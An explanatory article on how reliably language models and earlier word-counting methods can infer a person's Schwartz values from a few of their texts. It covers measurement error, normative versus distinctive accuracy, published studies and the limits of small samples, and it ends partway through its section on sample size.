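# How reliably AI models can infer a person's values from a few of their texts

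## What counts as inferring someone's values correctly

Inferring a person's values from text means estimating which broad goals, such as security, independence or the welfare of strangers, matter most to them. Psychologists have tried to do this by counting value-related words in essays, blog posts and social media updates. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt it from a handful of messages and usually produce a fluent description. Companies already build memory and representations of the user into their chatbots (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026, *AI and My Values*), so a wrong description can affect the answers a person gets.

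Suppose a user named Ana sends a chatbot five messages in one week: "Can you reword this so my manager doesn't think I'm annoyed?"; "Cheapest way from Leeds to Lisbon with a dog?"; "Need a polite excuse for skipping family dinner again"; "Does it look bad to quit after seven months?"; and "Short toast for my sister's wedding please, she hates fuss." A model asked what Ana values might answer that she values her independence, likes new experiences, cares about the people close to her, and places little importance on tradition or power over others.

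That reading is plausible, but nearly every step of it could be wrong. Ana may skip the dinners because she works nights. She may want to leave the job because the firm pays late, which would suggest a concern for security rather than novelty. Checking the portrait requires a definition of values, a way to measure them without using the messages, and a rule for scoring how well the portrait matches that measurement.

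### Values and their neighbours

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. A trait is a stable tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, and psychologists usually measure traits using the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait describes what a person is like, while a value concerns what the person believes they should be (Kimura, 2023, *Assessment of Personal Values for Data-Driven Human Resource Management*), so an untidy man can still value order.

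An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy or a party. In Yun and colleagues' distinction, a preference is what someone chooses over something else, like Ana's cheap ticket. Demographics are facts such as age, sex and nationality.

All of these are related, but only loosely, so inferring one correctly doesn't count as inferring the others. Schwartz (2023) writes in *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz*, a proposal for the European Social Survey, that most social scientists see values as deep motivations that guide or explain attitudes, opinions and actions. A correlation (r) runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across people. Altmann (2022), in *Sex Differences Partially Moderate the Relationships Between Personal Values…*, cites earlier research in which the correlations between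 values and Big Five traits had an average size of only .15, over 350 coefficients. A few pairs are much more strongly related (disagreeable people do tend to care more about power), but a model that infers someone's traits well has learned little about most of their values.

Inferring values from attitudes has a similar problem. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that separated two kinds of security value. Concern for a stable society strongly predicted the view that immigration does harm, but concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all. So a hostile post about immigration is some evidence that the writer values a stable society, but hardly any evidence that they value their own safety. And if a model correctly guesses that Ana is a woman of about thirty, anything it infers from this about her values depends on how much women of that age resemble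 one another.

### Schwartz's circle and its questionnaire

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, identified the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of values as the most commonly used in its field. Schwartz starts from three needs every human society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. He treats values as the goals people form in meeting those needs, and arranges them in a circle according to how well they go together in action. For example, defying an authority serves both independence and excitement, so those values are next to each other, but it conflicts with conformity, which is on the opposite side of the circle.

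The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and researchers may cut it into as many slices as they find useful. Schwartz's 1992 version had ten. The 2012 revision has 19, which fall into four broad groups:

| Broad group | Narrow values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
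| Conservation | Face (public image), personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity |
| Self-transcendence | Humility, benevolence as caring, benevolence as dependability, universalism as concern for all, as care for nature, and as tolerance |

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism, face and humility straddle borders between groups.

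Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that anything that correlates with one value tends to correlate with the others in an order that follows the circle of values. Religiosity, for example, correlates most strongly with tradition, then less and less with each value further round in either direction, until it reaches hedonism. One solid clue therefore gives some information about all 19 values. The ordering also makes mistaking a value for its neighbour a smaller error than mistaking it for its opposite.

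Researchers score the 19 values with the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is one sentence about an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and the respondent marks how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "values" never appears. The method is based on the assumption that people can recognise their own values in someone else even if they can't explain them. A value's raw score is the average of its three answers.

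Researchers then centre the scores by subtracting each person's average over all the items from each of that person's value scores. Suppose Ana averages 5.0 across the questionnaire and scores 5.3 on personal security, while another invented user, Ben, averages 3.6 and scores 4.2. Ana has the higher raw score for security, but Ben has the higher centred score, +0.6 to her +0.3, because he rates security further above his own average. Schwartz's reason for centring is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Nearly everyone rates nearly every value as fairly important, and people differ in which value they put first when two conflict.

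Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, are less sure that scores should be centred. A high average may reflect a habit of giving high ratings, but it may also mean that values guide the person more strongly in general, and centring removes that information. Centring also changes results. In the meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between valuing power and agreeableness is -.25 with raw scores and -.57 with centred ones. A comparison between a model's guesses and a questionnaire should at least treat both sets of scores the same way, since a model can have its own habit of scoring everything high.

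### What the questionnaire can get wrong

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result on repeated use with the same person. A common stand-in is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how well the items for one value agree with each other. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) computed it for 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The four broad groups of values came out well, with a mean alpha of .84. The 19 narrow values averaged .70, personal security only .58, and humility .47. (Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, have since found that the Chinese version measures the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people.)

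Those figures limit the correlation a language model can reach in any test. Random error in the questionnaire lowers every correlation with it, so even a model that inferred values perfectly could expect an r of at most about .84 for a typical narrow value and about .69 for humility, roughly the square roots of their reliabilities.

Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire can be perfectly repeatable and still record how people want to look instead of what they value. Kimura distinguishes deliberate image management from sincere self-flattery and notes that scores on a short form of the portrait questionnaire correlate moderately with a scale for image management. Evidence on personality traits is somewhat reassuring. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found that self-reports were on average no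 more flattering than reports by people who knew them, though that may only mean that friends flatter too.

The other measures also have problems. Reports by friends or partners avoid the respondent's vanity, but Kimura knew of no evidence in 2023 that they predict behaviour better than self-reports do. Implicit association tests, which infer values from reaction times, are harder to fake, but retests correlate at only about .45, which is low for something supposed to be stable. Even behaviour needs interpretation, because one act can serve several values, as Ana's missed dinners show.

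For these reasons self-report remains the usual standard, but a claim of "validity" may not involve it at all. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics with Large Language Models*, tested a value-reading tool on 791 blogs. For construct validity, they checked whether the scores reproduced Schwartz's circle, which they mostly did. For concurrent validity, meaning agreement with another measure of the same thing, they compared the scores with those from an older word-counting tool, and the correlations for the four matching broad groups of values ranged from .04 to .09. For predictive validity, they checked whether male and female bloggers differed in the directions that earlier research would suggest. A tool could give the expected results on all three tests while barely distinguishing one blogger from another, because none of the tests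 compares a blogger's scores with that blogger's self-reported values.

### From correlations to individual people

An r of .30 is hard to picture. One way to make it concrete is to ask how often the estimate would put a person on the correct side of the median, that is, in the upper or lower half of people on some value. If both the estimates and the true scores follow a normal distribution, the answer is

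P(correct side) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The formula has a simple geometry. Plot everyone by true score and estimated score, draw the two median lines, and stretch the plot until the cloud of points is round. The lines now cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the misplaced people are those in the two wedges of that angle. Their share of the full circle is arccos(r)/π, and everyone else is on the correct side.

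For r = .30, the arcsine is 0.305. Dividing that by π and adding 0.5 gives 0.597, so the estimate places about 60 people in 100 in the correct half, compared with 50 for a coin flip. The figure is about 70 for r = .58 and reaches 90 only at about r = .95. These are averages over everybody. Extreme cases are easier, but at r = .30 the estimate still places a person whose true score is two standard deviations above the average, higher than about 98% of people, in the wrong half about a quarter of the time.

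Portraits also contain several claims, and Ana's contains five. If each claim has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others (they aren't quite independent, given the circle), all five are right about 8% of the time. At 70% each, the figure is about 17%.

Some textbooks give higher numbers. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* converts an r of .30 into 65 correct out of 100 by adding half of r to one half. That rule is exact when r describes two variables that are already split into equal halves. The arcsine figure is lower because splitting continuous scores at the median discards information, which reduces the correlation from .30 to about .19.

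Many studies report classification accuracy, the share of people whom a model puts in the right category, instead of correlations. Accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of people who belong to the category. If 85 of every 100 people care more about their friends than about power, a model that puts everyone in that group is 85% accurate even if it ignores their texts. Kimura's review cites a system that classified people's values from their archived emails with an accuracy of .858 for power. The categories in its training data were unequal in size, and Kimura doesn't give the base rate, so we can't tell from that figure how much the emails contributed. Splitting people at the median avoids this problem because it makes the base rate 50%.

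### Knowing people and knowing a person

A larger version of the base-rate problem affects whole portraits. People's value priorities differ a lot, but the average order is much the same nearly everywhere, as *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports from data on 82 countries. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, caring for close others and being dependable rank highest, followed by self-direction. Tradition ranks third from the bottom, above the two kinds of power.

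Ana's portrait describes her as independent, caring towards those close to her, fond of new experiences, and uninterested in tradition or power. Almost all of this matches the average human profile. Only the love of new experiences departs from it, since stimulation usually ranks thirteenth of the 19 values.

The example below shows how well this can work for a model that knows nothing about the person. The "average" column gives Schwartz and Cieciuch's median centred scores for five values, rounded. They caution against treating these scores as norms, since most of the samples were convenience samples. The scores for Ana and Ben are invented to differ from the average by equal amounts in opposite directions.

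| Value | Average | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence as caring | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Self-direction of action | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Societal security | 0.3 | -0.4 | 1.0 |
| Tradition | -0.7 | -1.2 | -0.2 |
| Power over people | -1.4 | -1.0 | -1.8 |

A model could ignore the messages and give everyone the average column as their portrait. Compared down the column, that portrait would correlate at .83 with Ana's scores and .88 with Ben's. Most researchers would consider either correlation high. But because Ana and Ben get the same portrait, it can't show which of them cares more about independence or any other value. Even Ana's and Ben's own scores correlate with each other at .46, although the two are opposites relative to the average.

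The remedy is to subtract the average from every score before comparing. Ana's scores become -0.3, +0.6, -0.7, -0.5 and +0.4, Ben's are the same with the signs reversed, and the know-nothing model's portrait becomes a row of zeros. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* divides a profile into a normative component, the sample averages, and a distinctive component, the individual's departures from them. Normative accuracy means being right about a person only because they resemble the average person or group, while distinctive accuracy means being right about how they differ.

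*Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a 1955 paper by the psychologist Lee Cronbach, is still the standard reference on this problem. It analysed the scores that researchers then used to measure how well people understand others. When a judge guesses how much each of several people holds each of several values, the total squared error depends on four things. Elevation is whether the judge's ratings are too high or too low overall. Differential elevation is whether the judge knows which people have high scores across all the values. Stereotype accuracy is whether the judge knows which values people in general rate highly. Differential accuracy is whether the judge knows which person is high on which value, after accounting for those averages. Centring removes both elevation terms, because every person's average becomes zero. It doesn't remove stereotype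 accuracy, so a know-nothing model can still score well by guessing that everyone has the typical values.

Computing the correlation across people separately for each value guards against a model that gives everyone the same score, because that model would show no correlation. But a model could still guess a person's age and country and assign them the average for that group. Its scores would then differ between people, and some would be right. To rule this out, researchers also need to subtract the group's average.

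Normative accuracy is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about Ana. With no information about her, the average is the best available guess, and a model should rely on it when five messages contain little information about her.

### How well humans do it

People who know someone well provide a useful benchmark, though their judgments match the person's self-reports less closely than many people expect. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared the two kinds of report. The median correlation was .47 for the four broad groups of values and .51 for the Big Five. On the median test, these correspond to about 66 and 67 right out of 100. Correcting for unreliability in both questionnaires raised the medians above .65, so part of the disagreement comes from measurement error rather than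 misjudgment.

Narrow values are harder to judge. In *Value structure and priorities*, Skimina and Cieciuch (2018) asked 422 people in Poland, mostly friends, couples and relatives, to fill in an earlier version of the questionnaire for themselves and for each other. Agreement on the 19 values averaged .35, or about 61 right out of 100, and ranged from .17 for face to .53 for hedonism. Yet when averaged over the whole sample, the order in which people ranked one another's values correlated at .95 with the order in which they ranked their own. This is an example of the normative problem, because the .95 figure alone would suggest that spouses and friends judge each other's values almost perfectly.

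For traits, Skimina and Cieciuch cite meta-analyses in which agreement ranges from about .30 for agreeableness to .45 for extraversion, and up to .48 when the judge is a family member. Strangers do best on traits that show often and plainly in behaviour, especially extraversion. Being told what someone cares about doesn't obviously help strangers judge their personality. In *Information quality in personality judgment*, 344 students who had never met rated each other's personalities in small groups, after disclosing either three things very important to them in life or three facts that set them apart from others. Neither kind of disclosure gave a clear overall advantage in accuracy, although the students believed they had learned more from the values.

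## What traces values and traits leave in writing

Psychologists and computer scientists were looking for signs of personality in essays, blogs and Facebook posts years before there were chatbots built on large language models. Their programs turned each text into numbers and compared them with the writer's answers to a questionnaire. The results give a rough idea of how much ordinary writing reveals about a person's traits and values. A language model may interpret this evidence better, but it is still limited by how much of it the text contains.

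### From text to a score

The oldest method uses a fixed dictionary. Researchers draw up a list of words for each category, and a program works out what share of a text comes from each list:

score for a category = words from that category's list / all words in the text

Dictionary programs report the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. The best-known dictionary, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), had more than 60 categories in its 2007 version, such as pronouns, anger and family. Its makers didn't design it around Schwartz's theory, so Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, built a dictionary based on the ten-value version of that theory. They collected candidate words from value questionnaires, a map of value terms and a list of the most common words on the web. At least two experts judged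 each word, and each accepted word was assigned to a single value. The team then kept only words that tended to occur alongside others for the same value in at least two of four collections of text, which left 1,068. A writer's final scores are relative to their overall use of value words, much as centring makes questionnaire scores relative to a person's average.

Words in the dictionary count towards a value whichever side the writer takes. "Safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security, for example, on the assumption that people who care about security mention it more often, whether to praise it or to complain that it's missing.

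Ana's five messages total 48 words. If a dictionary lists "family" and "sister" under benevolence and "polite" under conformity, she scores 4.2% for benevolence and 2.1% for conformity, even though "polite" and "family" both come from a message about getting out of a family dinner. In a text this short, each matching word changes a score by about two percentage points.

Another method is to learn from data what each word indicates, rather than deciding in advance. Researchers collect text from thousands of people who have also filled in a questionnaire, and a program finds the words that go with high and low scores. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, did this for the Big Five with 66,732 Facebook users.

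1. The program splits each user's posts into words, emoticons and punctuation, and picks out phrases of two or three words that occur together much more often than chance would predict. The measure is log[p(phrase) / (p(word 1) × p(word 2) × …)], which is high for "happy birthday" because the two words turn up together so often.
2. It sorts words that tend to appear in the same posts into 2,000 topics. One of them contains "human", "spiritual", "existence" and "universe". A user's score for a topic is the sum, over all words, of p(topic given the word) × p(word given the user).
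3. It drops words, phrases and topics with no clear relation to the trait and compresses the rest, which takes the number of predictors from 51,060 to 5,106.
4. It fits a ridge regression, which looks for the weights w that minimise Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λΣw². The second term penalises large weights, so the formula can't depend heavily on a word that a few anxious users happened to like.

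The formula takes a new user's posts and gives a score for each trait. Words like "party", "stoked" and "pumped" are associated with a high extraversion score, while "computer", "probably" and "apparently" are associated with a low one.

A third family of methods uses word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program derives for a word from the other words that tend to appear near it. "Sister" and "brother" get similar lists. Averaging the lists for every word in a text gives one list for the whole text. Researchers can put that list into a regression, or measure how close it is to the average for a set of words about security. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) note in *Taking a SEAT* that embeddings were a response to the limitations of word counts, and that one advantage is that a word missing from every dictionary can still contribute. But a plain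 average loses word order, so "Ana envies her sister" and "her sister envies Ana" get the same list.

### Traits in Facebook posts

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 4,824 other users. Its predictions correlated with self-reports at .43 for openness, .42 for extraversion, .37 for conscientiousness and .35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The average correlation of .38 corresponds to placing about 62 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. Every user had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,107, more than eighty times as many as Ana has given the chatbot.

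For 745 of these users, a friend had also rated their personality. The language scores correlated with self-reports at .39 on average, and the friends' ratings at .32. This comparison favors the program because the friends had answered only two questions per trait, and Park and colleagues put the usual range for people who know someone well at .40 to .60. Averaging the friend's rating with the language score raised the correlation to .45, so the posts contained information that the friends' ratings had missed. The language scores were also fairly stable, with predictions from one six-month period correlating at about .70 with predictions from the next.

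The predicted scores distinguished between traits less well than the questionnaires did. Conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at only .17 in the questionnaires, but at .44 in the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that the two traits share much of their vocabulary. Both go with words like "great" and "wonderful", and with an absence of "damn" and "bullshit". A model may therefore rate a cheerful writer who never swears as organised and hard-working just because they seem pleasant.

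Learned vocabularies do better than dictionaries. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 75,000 Facebook users by their co-author H. Andrew Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the values circle), in which learned features gave correlations of .31 to .41, compared with .21 to .29 for dictionary categories. This matters here because most of the early work on values used dictionaries.

### Values in posts, tweets and essays

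In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) had 799 Reddit users fill in a 21-item portrait questionnaire. The median user had written about 15,500 words. No single LIWC category correlated with any value much above .18, and the strongest links were with words that aren't obviously moral. For example, people high in self-transcendence wrote more about health and used more words of worry, while people high in hedonism swore more and wrote less about work. People who used more family words tended to be less open to change (r = -.16), so the family words in Ana's messages, their most countable feature, are very weak evidence against the independent, novelty-seeking portrait.

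Combining all the categories in a regression gave correlations of .35 to .41 with the questionnaire, about as high as Park's for traits. But Chen and colleagues don't say that they tested the regressions on new people. Their regressions explained 14% to 18% of the variance, while a regression with roughly 50 predictors and 799 people would explain about 6% even if the predictors were pure noise. A separate analysis is more trustworthy because they tested it on people held back from training. In that analysis, a program classified each user as above or below the median on each value. Its accuracy, averaged across the two groups, was 56% to 59%, which corresponds to an r of roughly .17 to .26. Even these figures are slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues tried many kinds of classifier and reported the best one for each value.

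At IBM, Gou, Zhou and Yang (2013, *KnowMe and ShareMe*) built a system that computed Big Five traits, values and "needs" such as closeness and curiosity from a person's 200 latest public tweets. They compared its output with questionnaires from 256 colleagues. The correlations for individual dimensions were between .05 and .2, which means 52 to 56 correct guesses out of 100.

The abstract gives a very different impression. It says that for over 80.8% of participants, computed scores for all three types of trait correlated significantly with test scores. To get this figure, Gou and colleagues ranked participants by how well the two sets of scores matched, then measured the correlation in larger and larger groups, starting with the best-matched people. The correlation stopped being significant at 80.8% of the sample for the Big Five and at 98% for values. But even if the system produced random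 numbers, some people would match well by luck, and a group of the luckiest would show a correlation. The 80.8% is therefore not the share of people the system described correctly. Participants rated the accuracy of their value portraits 3.13 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat", and a description of the average person might well have earned the same.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues checked their dictionary against questionnaires, using essays and Facebook updates. In the essays, which people wrote about their values and their past week, seven of the ten values correlated significantly with self-reports, at .12 to .31. In the Facebook updates, six did, at .10 to .16. Security, conformity and power did not correlate significantly in either. Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared whole value profiles. When they removed the part of the profile that everyone shares (see the previous section), the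 match between text and questionnaire fell from .41 to .20 for the essays and from .33 to .10 for Facebook. For close acquaintances judging each other, they cite .66 from the study by Dobewall and colleagues.

The dictionary scores weren't stable either. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in two successive years, the relative scores from one year correlated with those from the next at only .32 on average, with a low of .16 for power. People's values don't change that fast, so most of the difference probably comes from what the bloggers happened to write about.

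| Study | Text | What it inferred | Method | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Facebook, 4,824 users | Big Five | Learned vocabulary | .35 to .43 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reddit, 799 users | Broad value groups and hedonism | LIWC with trained classifiers | About .17 to .26 (converted from accuracy) |
| Gou and colleagues | Twitter, 256 users | Big Five, values, needs | Dictionaries | .05 to .2 |
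| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Essays | Ten values | Values dictionary | .12 to .31 for seven values |
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Facebook | Ten values | Values dictionary | .10 to .16 for six values |

Traits probably leave somewhat clearer traces in writing than values do, but the difference between the top and bottom rows likely overstates this. Writing is a kind of behaviour, and traits are tendencies in behaviour, whereas a value is a reason for acting that a text may never mention. But the two rows also differ in method. Park and colleagues had tens of thousands of personality questionnaires from which to learn a vocabulary, and no study in the table had comparable data for values. When the methods are closer, most of the gap disappears. Dictionary categories gave .21 to .29 for traits on Facebook and the equivalent of .17 to .26 for values on Reddit. In the IBM study, which used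 the same people and tweets for both, traits and values did about equally badly. It is safer to conclude that word counts detect values only faintly than that values are invisible in text.

### The case for language over questionnaires

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) went further in *Values in Words*, suggesting that weak correlations of this kind may be due to flaws in the questionnaire, and that language may be the better guide to what people value. They asked 767 people online to write for six minutes about the values that guide their lives and for another six about what they had done in the past week. Participants also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, an older relative of the PVQ-RR. A program then grouped words that tended to occur together, which produced 16 themes in the values essays, such as faith, empathy and honesty, and 27 in the behaviour essays, such as chores, gaming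 and pet care. Counting any correlation of at least .10 in either direction, the value themes were related to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire's ten values were related to only six.

The argument is partly right, because someone who writes that they want to be a good mother has named something that Schwartz's list can only approximate. Luck doesn't explain the result either, since chance alone would produce two or three correlations of that size among the 432 pairs of 16 themes and 27 behaviours, and one or two among the questionnaire's 270 pairs.

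Both the values and the behaviours are measured by counting words in the same person's writing, and some words count towards both. The word "child" belongs to a family theme in both sets of essays, and "spend" and "money" belong to both the value theme of indulgence and the behaviour theme of fiscal concerns. A person who tends to write about children or money will therefore score high on both measures, whatever they value. The questionnaire scores don't have this advantage because they aren't based on word counts. Ponizovskiy and colleagues similarly note that themes derived from a set of texts will naturally explain more of those texts than categories from a theory.

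Boyd and colleagues repeated the analysis on status updates from 130,828 Facebook users, this time removing words that appeared in both sets of themes. But they now drew the values and the behaviours from the same posts. "God" counts towards the value theme of religion and "bless" towards the behaviour theme of religiosity, so a user who types "God bless" adds to both.

The effects are also small. A correlation of .10 puts about 53 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. It's also not obvious that a good measure of values should predict pet care or yard work at all. An essay about one's most important values is a self-report too, so it is weak evidence about Ana, who has never told the chatbot what her values are. A fairer test would use both measures to predict something recorded elsewhere, such as donations or attendance at religious services. Without such a test, Boyd and colleagues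 have shown only that the subjects people write about in one place predict the subjects they write about in another.

### Recognising a value in a passage

Word-counting studies infer an author's values or traits directly from the text. A language model that describes a user can instead identify the value a message expresses, then attribute that value to the sender. Researchers often test only the first step, but a model can identify the value correctly and still be wrong to attribute it to the sender.

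Even recognizing the value expressed in a text is difficult for language models. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. The models chose the reference answer 68.3% of the time on average, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, did so 85.9% of the time. The reference answer was among a model's top three choices in 89.2% of cases, so many of the errors were confusions between plausible values.

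These texts were relatively clear. Two other language models had labelled 43,165 candidates and agreed on about a third, and the test set came from the highest-scoring of those. Even so, two people labelling the same text independently chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. A single human label matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma's did. Language models had produced the reference labels, so this doesn't show that Gemma is better than people at the task.

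More worryingly, many errors went in one direction. The models mistook universalism (concern for all people and for nature) for benevolence (concern for those close to us) in 29.5% of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. A model might therefore read a demand for equal access to medicine as being about kindness. The models also tended to mistake conformity for security, and tradition for conformity.

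Errors like these don't cancel out as a user writes more. Suppose a user sends 100 messages that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. At the average rates that Chetvergov and colleagues report, and counting only confusions between those two values, the models would label about 50 messages as universalism and 111 as benevolence. A person who cares equally about strangers and friends would seem to care more than twice as much about friends, and more messages would make this wrong result look more certain.

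Across all ten values, the models overstated openness to change by about 5 percentage points and understated conservation by 3. Ana's portrait leans the same way, since it includes independence and new experiences but not tradition. The errors varied a lot between models. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma made most such confusions fairly rarely. The models named in the study are mostly small, with downloadable weights, so its average may understate what the strongest current systems can do.

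Values are less clearly marked in ordinary text than in a test set where each item expresses exactly one value. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) describes moral and value signals in text as "often indirect, sparse, and diffuse". In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Human annotators found no value in about half of the sentences. A system had to decide which of the 19 narrow values, if any, each sentence expressed. Yeste and Rosso calculated an F1 score for each value, which combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and averaged the 19 scores. A perfect score is 1.

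The best system, a small model trained on thousands of labelled sentences, scored .314. Three older, open general language models without such training scored between .17 and .24, even though their instructions defined every value. Yeste and Rosso describe these scores as a lower bound, since better prompting or a few examples might raise them. Giving the models the whole article instead of one sentence did not reliably improve their answers.

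One error shows how a model can mistake a topic for a value. A commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better, which human annotators labelled as concern for rules. The trained model got this right on its own, but when the researchers added a description of societal security to its input, it added that value too, apparently because migration and security so often go together. Yeste and Rosso discourage using such systems to profile individuals.

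There may not always be a single right answer about which values a text expresses. Dobrinoiu and colleagues asked five people to label the values in 50 short statements by Dutch citizens about energy policy. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored .014 for values and .51 for topic. The study was tiny and the list of possible labels was long, but it suggests that readers can see what a text is about and still disagree about which value lies behind it.

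### From the passage to its author

A model that correctly recognises every value in a text must still work out who holds each one. Chetvergov and colleagues did not ask their annotators to record this, so a model could get full marks on their test without identifying who holds any of the values. In Ana's last message, for example, "She hates fuss" expresses a clear preference, but it is her sister's rather than Ana's.

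Quotation causes the same problem on a larger scale. When Ana writes "Can you reword this", she presumably pastes in a draft, which may include the email from her manager that she is answering. If the manager writes at length about targets and winning, most of the achievement words in the conversation are the manager's. People also paste in articles they disagree with, and a program that counts words will attribute those views to them.

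A joke can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing its words. If a man gives his savings to his brother and then writes "obviously money is all that matters," he is joking. His friends can tell because they know him, but a model that has only five of his messages has to guess from their tone.

When users role-play, the values they express belong to a character. Someone who asks a chatbot for a speech by a merciless emperor may want power, or may just need the speech for a game. Published fiction poses the same problem, but Ponizovskiy and colleagues included novels and stories among the texts for their dictionary because they considered fiction likely to express its authors' values. Perhaps it does on average, over a whole book, but inferring an author's values from a villain's lines would be rash.

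People who write for work usually don't choose their subject. A fundraiser who edits an appeal for the rainforest uses the vocabulary of universalism because the job requires it, and a safety inspector writes about danger for the same reason. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in American party manifestos. Democratic manifestos referred to self-direction less often than Republican ones did, although surveys tend to associate that value with the political left. They attribute this to the Republican party treating individual freedom as a tradition to defend. A reader who inferred from these references that Republican voters care more about openness to change would probably be wrong.

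People write for an audience even when they write sincerely and in their own voice. In both the essays and the Facebook updates, people who used many power words did not score higher on power in the questionnaire. Their use of these words correlated most strongly with self-direction, while the use of benevolence words correlated with conformity. Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate that people hesitate to express values that others disapprove of, so talking openly about power is a sign of independence, while talking about kindness is partly a sign of wanting to fit in. If they are right, a kind message could be better evidence that the writer is polite than that they are kind, even when a model interprets the message correctly.

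The absence of a topic is the easiest evidence to misread. Ana's messages never mention nature, religion or her country, and a portrait that ranks her values has to place these somewhere, usually near the bottom. But few people bring up their deepest commitments while looking for a cheap ticket. Suppose that people who care a lot about nature mention it in one message out of 50, that everyone else does so in one out of 200, and that the two groups are equally large. The chance that Ana belongs to the first group is 50% before we read anything, and still 48% after five messages that don't mention nature. If exactly one of the five had mentioned it, the chance would have risen to 79%. A dictionary, though, gives her five messages a score of zero for nature, the same score it would give a thousand messages that never mentioned it.

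## How much text is needed, and of what kind

Ana wrote her five messages in a week when her sister was getting married and her job was going badly. A month later she might ask about a tax form, a rash and a birthday cake. Her values are presumably the same in both weeks, but a program that scored the messages would probably infer different values from each set, in large part because the topics differ. Mood and audience also matter, since almost anyone sounds warmer in a wedding toast than in a note to a manager.

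Even a whole conversation can give too little evidence of someone's personality, or misleading evidence. *Revealing Personality Traits* (2024) presents 1,924 television dialogues by 72 speakers, labeled for the personality each speaker shows in a single dialogue and overall. A dialogue has 17 utterances on average, about half of them by the speaker in question. "Uncertain" is a common label for single dialogues because they contain so little evidence, and a clear impression from one dialogue sometimes differs from the speaker's overall label. Such differences may be more common with real people, who are probably less consistent than scripted characters.

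### The arithmetic of small samples

Psychologists have long had the same problem with short questionnaires, and their formulas also work for texts. Suppose a program gives each text a score for security. That score has two parts:

score of one text = the writer's usual level + whatever is peculiar to that text

Let r be the correlation between the scores of two texts by the same author, measured across many authors. Differences between writers' usual levels then account for a share r of the variance in scores, and the peculiarities of single texts account for the other 1 − r. Averaging k texts leaves the usual level as it is but shrinks the variance from peculiarities to (1 − r)/k, because an anxious message and a carefree one partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the writer's usual level:

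reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The formula for attenuation then gives the correlation that researchers can expect to see when both of their measures contain random error:

observable correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of text scores × reliability of questionnaire)

The true correlation is what researchers would find with unlimited text and a perfect questionnaire. It is usually well below 1, because what people write is only partly connected to what they value.

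The table below is illustrative and assumes that scores from two texts by the same author correlate at .10, that the true correlation is .50, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of .72, close to the average for Schwartz's narrow values. The last column shows how many people out of 100 the text scores would put in the same half as the questionnaire does.

| Number of texts | Reliability of text scores | Observable correlation | Same half, out of 100 |
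|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .13 | 54 |
| 5 | .36 | .25 | 58 |
| 10 | .53 | .31 | 60 |
| 50 | .85 | .39 | 63 |
| 500 | .98 | .42 | 64 |

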